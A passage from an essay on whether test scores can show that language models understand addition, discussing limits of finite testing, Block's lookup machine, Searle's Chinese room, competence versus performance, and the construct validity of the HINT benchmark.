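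The proof requires that the network's only input is the current view. A language model that writes out its working also has all its earlier steps as input, and Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests is then enough in general. For any finite set of tests chosen in advance, his proof constructs a network that passes them all and fails later. He uses abstract symbols, but the construction also applies to the carry in a sum such as 444 + 555. Every column adds up to 9, so each column passes on whatever carry it receives. No carry enters the rightmost column, so none should appear in the others.

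The constructed network looks up the right carry in a table, but it also has a component that reads all the earlier columns and pushes towards the wrong carry. The push grows with the length of the sum. If the longest test has 100 symbols, the strength of the push at column *i*, compared with the lead of the right answer, is

4(*i* + 2) / (2*i* + 311).

The network makes a mistake once this ratio exceeds 1. At column 46, the last that fits into 100 symbols, the ratio is 0.48. At column 151 it is 612/613, and the network is still right. At column 152 it is 616/615, and the network produces an incorrect carry. It keeps that carry from then on, so an adder that relied on the network would write 0 instead of 9 in every later column. A test of 1,000 symbols would miss a similar network that first fails beyond that length.

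This is a quus-like adder that someone could build. The theorem shows that testing a language model's answers can't rule out this kind of failure, but it doesn't predict that ordinary models will fail this way. Examining a model's internal workings might rule it out. Mohsenvand also proves that a finite check is again enough if earlier steps always shift every score by less than half the narrowest lead. The problem can't arise in Sketchpad, because a network whose input is three cells can't distinguish the fifth column from the five-thousandth.

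### What the certificate leaves out

The runtime lines up the two numbers, starts at the right, moves one column left after each step and puts the carry in its place. The network supplies every digit of the result, but the runtime solves Podlaskowski's combination problem with a few hundred lines of conventional code. Mohsenvand's formal proofs assume that this code carries out the school methods correctly and never shows the network a view outside the 2,446. He has some evidence for the second assumption. A test version of the code encountered no other view in 1,000 random problems for each method, and the runtime checks for one at every step.

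Kripke's lecture helps explain why the sheet matters. As Burgess recounts, a machine with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length, because it has to remember only the carry, but it can't do the same for multiplication. In Sketchpad, the sheet stores the partial products, so the network doesn't need to.

The certificate also does not cover word problems. Another version of the network determines when to use the sheet and what to calculate, and it selected the wrong calculation for about 7% of the word problems held back for testing.

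Certified exactness is weak evidence of understanding because a stored table of the 2,446 views would also be certified. The network was trained on every view, so it didn't have to generalise. Before this training it passed only 12, all of which just required copying a digit. The complete system adds numbers of any length without error, but the network learned only to handle single columns, and people wrote the part that combines them into a sum. The network is like a pupil who can add two digits when a teacher points at them.

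People, on the other hand, understand addition and still make slips. Exactness is therefore neither enough for understanding nor necessary for it.

### From the rule to the concept

Even without a supervising program, "having the rule" can mean being able to state it or being able to carry it out. Barman and colleagues found that models could often do one but not the other. They asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a list were positive and told it to scan from left to right until it found a counterexample. The instruction helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

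In another experiment, the researchers gave models 500 yes-or-no geometry problems, such as whether three points lie on a line. Each prompt stated the criterion to use. Guessing would get half the answers right, so the researchers also checked the working. Llama-3.1-70B gave a right answer with sound working 69% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 did so 17.6% of the time.

The concept of addition also seems to include more than a method for finding sums. A child who has it knows that three apples and five apples make eight, that taking five away again leaves three, and that 8 is more than 5. A machine could follow the column method perfectly without knowing any of this. Defining the concept narrowly, as the ability to compute sums, would make premise 4 much harder to defend.

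Testers rarely need to check all these abilities in people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, explains that people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the usual misunderstandings. The paper calls such a set a keystone. A keystone works for a machine only if the machine misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do. The models in the study defined literary, psychological and game-theoretic concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but often failed to recognise or produce examples of what they had just defined.

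That study tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on concepts outside arithmetic, but its reasoning also applies to arithmetic. A few addition problems that require carrying are a good test of a child because teachers know which mistakes children are likely to make. Saxton and colleagues' networks failed to add seven 1s correctly, a mistake no teacher would think to check for in a child who can add long rows of numbers.

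### Three accounts of understanding

Whether premise 4 holds depends on what understanding is. On a *behavioural* account, understanding addition means being able to do what people who understand it can do. Scores are then direct evidence of whether a machine understands addition, provided that the tests cover everything from sums to word problems and explanations. The quus argument still limits what scores can prove, for people as well as machines.

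Ned Block attacked this account in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and looks up its replies. The machine would talk as well as a person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own. He concluded that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it.

The usual reply is that no such machine could exist, because it would need too many entries. Block was arguing about what intelligence is, so he needed the machine to be possible only in principle, but the reply is useful to a tester. A table of all sums of two numbers with up to 20 digits would have 10⁴⁰ entries, far more than any network could store, so a high score on random 20-digit sums rules out a table of whole problems. The network could still be using smaller tables, such as Sketchpad's, or a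 collection of heuristics.

*Mechanistic* accounts build on Block's conclusion by examining the inside of the system. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has the first when it forms an internal feature that connects the different appearances of one thing, the second when it connects such features into facts about the world, and the third when it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact mechanism that links them. The small network that switched from memorised sums to rotations around a circle seems to fit the third description, at least for its 113 numbers. Beckmann and Queloz add that models often use several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, so their understanding may be very different from a person's.

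A critic can object that a mechanism is only a more efficient way to get the same answers. John Searle held a similar view. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a room with a rule book, matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside receive perfect answers to their questions, yet he understands no Chinese. He argued that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a computer also only follows rules for handling symbols. In his view, when we say that adding machines know how to add, we are attributing our own understanding to them.

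Sums written in letters are an arithmetical version of Searle's Chinese room. A person using Yan and colleagues' addition table could work out that dcce + dae = adaa without realising that the letters stood for digits. Many critics reply to Searle that the whole system of man, rule book and room understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. By the same argument, Sketchpad's network, sheet and runtime would together count as understanding. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and still not understand Chinese.

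In arithmetic, part of what the letter-adder lacks is easy to test. Someone could ask them to hand over "a" apples, or to say which of "h" and "v" is more. If they learned to do this, most people would say they now understood the letters as numbers. Searle would not accept the same performance as understanding in a machine, since he thought cameras and robot arms would only give it more symbols to handle. If he is right, no score could establish understanding, and premise 4 is false for every program.

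### Competence and performance

In linguistics, Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, what the speaker does on a given occasion. His theory described an ideal speaker, free of distractions, errors and limits on memory. Someone who multiplies two 20-digit numbers by hand will probably make a mistake, but we wouldn't conclude that they can't multiply.

The distinction can also protect a machine from unfair conclusions, for example when a model fails a sum because it has run out of tokens. But anyone could use it to explain away every failure. A person who always says that 19 + 19 is 28 might know how to add but forget the carries, or might have learned to add without carrying. It is reasonable to require anyone who blames a limit to name it and show that the learner succeeds without it. If the person gets 38 when they write the carries down, memory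 was probably to blame.

Comparisons between models and people are misleading when the two are tested under different conditions. Andrew Lampinen (2024) gives an example in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* Earlier studies had found that people handled deeply nested sentences better than language models, but the people had received instructions and practice that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, large models did better than the people had, even on more deeply nested sentences.

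Comparing people with networks on HINT would need similar care. People already know what 3 and + mean, while Li and colleagues' networks had to learn this from scratch. Replacing every digit and operator with an invented sign would remove that advantage, though people would still know how to count. People and networks should also learn the unusual rules for subtraction and division in the same way, either from a statement or from examples, and both should be able to write out intermediate steps.

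### Does HINT measure concept learning?

Psychologists faced a similar problem in testing intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They call such an attribute a construct, and a test has *construct validity* if it measures the construct it is named for. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that a tester has to state what observable effects the construct should have and then check whether the scores fit. Samuel Messick later described two general ways a test can fall short, which are leaving out part of the construct and producing scores that depend on something else.

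HINT is meant to measure how well a machine learns generalisable concepts in perception, syntax and semantics, but it leaves out much of what people mean by knowing a number or an operation. Learners only work out the value of an expression. They never have to find the missing number in ? × 8 = 40, say which of two expressions is larger, or match a number to a set of objects.

The scores also depend on whether a system can write the answer, most clearly on problems with large values. Li and colleagues' neuro-symbolic machine did far better on these than the best transformer. The gap could mean that only the machine had learned what × means, or just that the transformer had never learned to write numbers above 100. A tester could separate these explanations by training both systems to say which of two expressions is larger, so that neither has to write a number. They would train on values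 up to 100 and then be tested on larger ones.

HINT already includes one check in the spirit of Cronbach and Meehl. If the main score measures an ability to learn concepts, it should predict how well a learner picks up new symbols. For the best transformer, the main score predicted performance well on a new symbol for 11 but poorly on a new operator for the arithmetic mean, where the transformer scored only about half as well. A proper check would compare many learners to see whether those with higher main scores also learn new symbols better.

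Another check would be to give the test to people who clearly have the concepts. If numerate adults with pencil and paper scored badly on the long expressions, a machine's low score on them couldn't show that it lacks the concepts.
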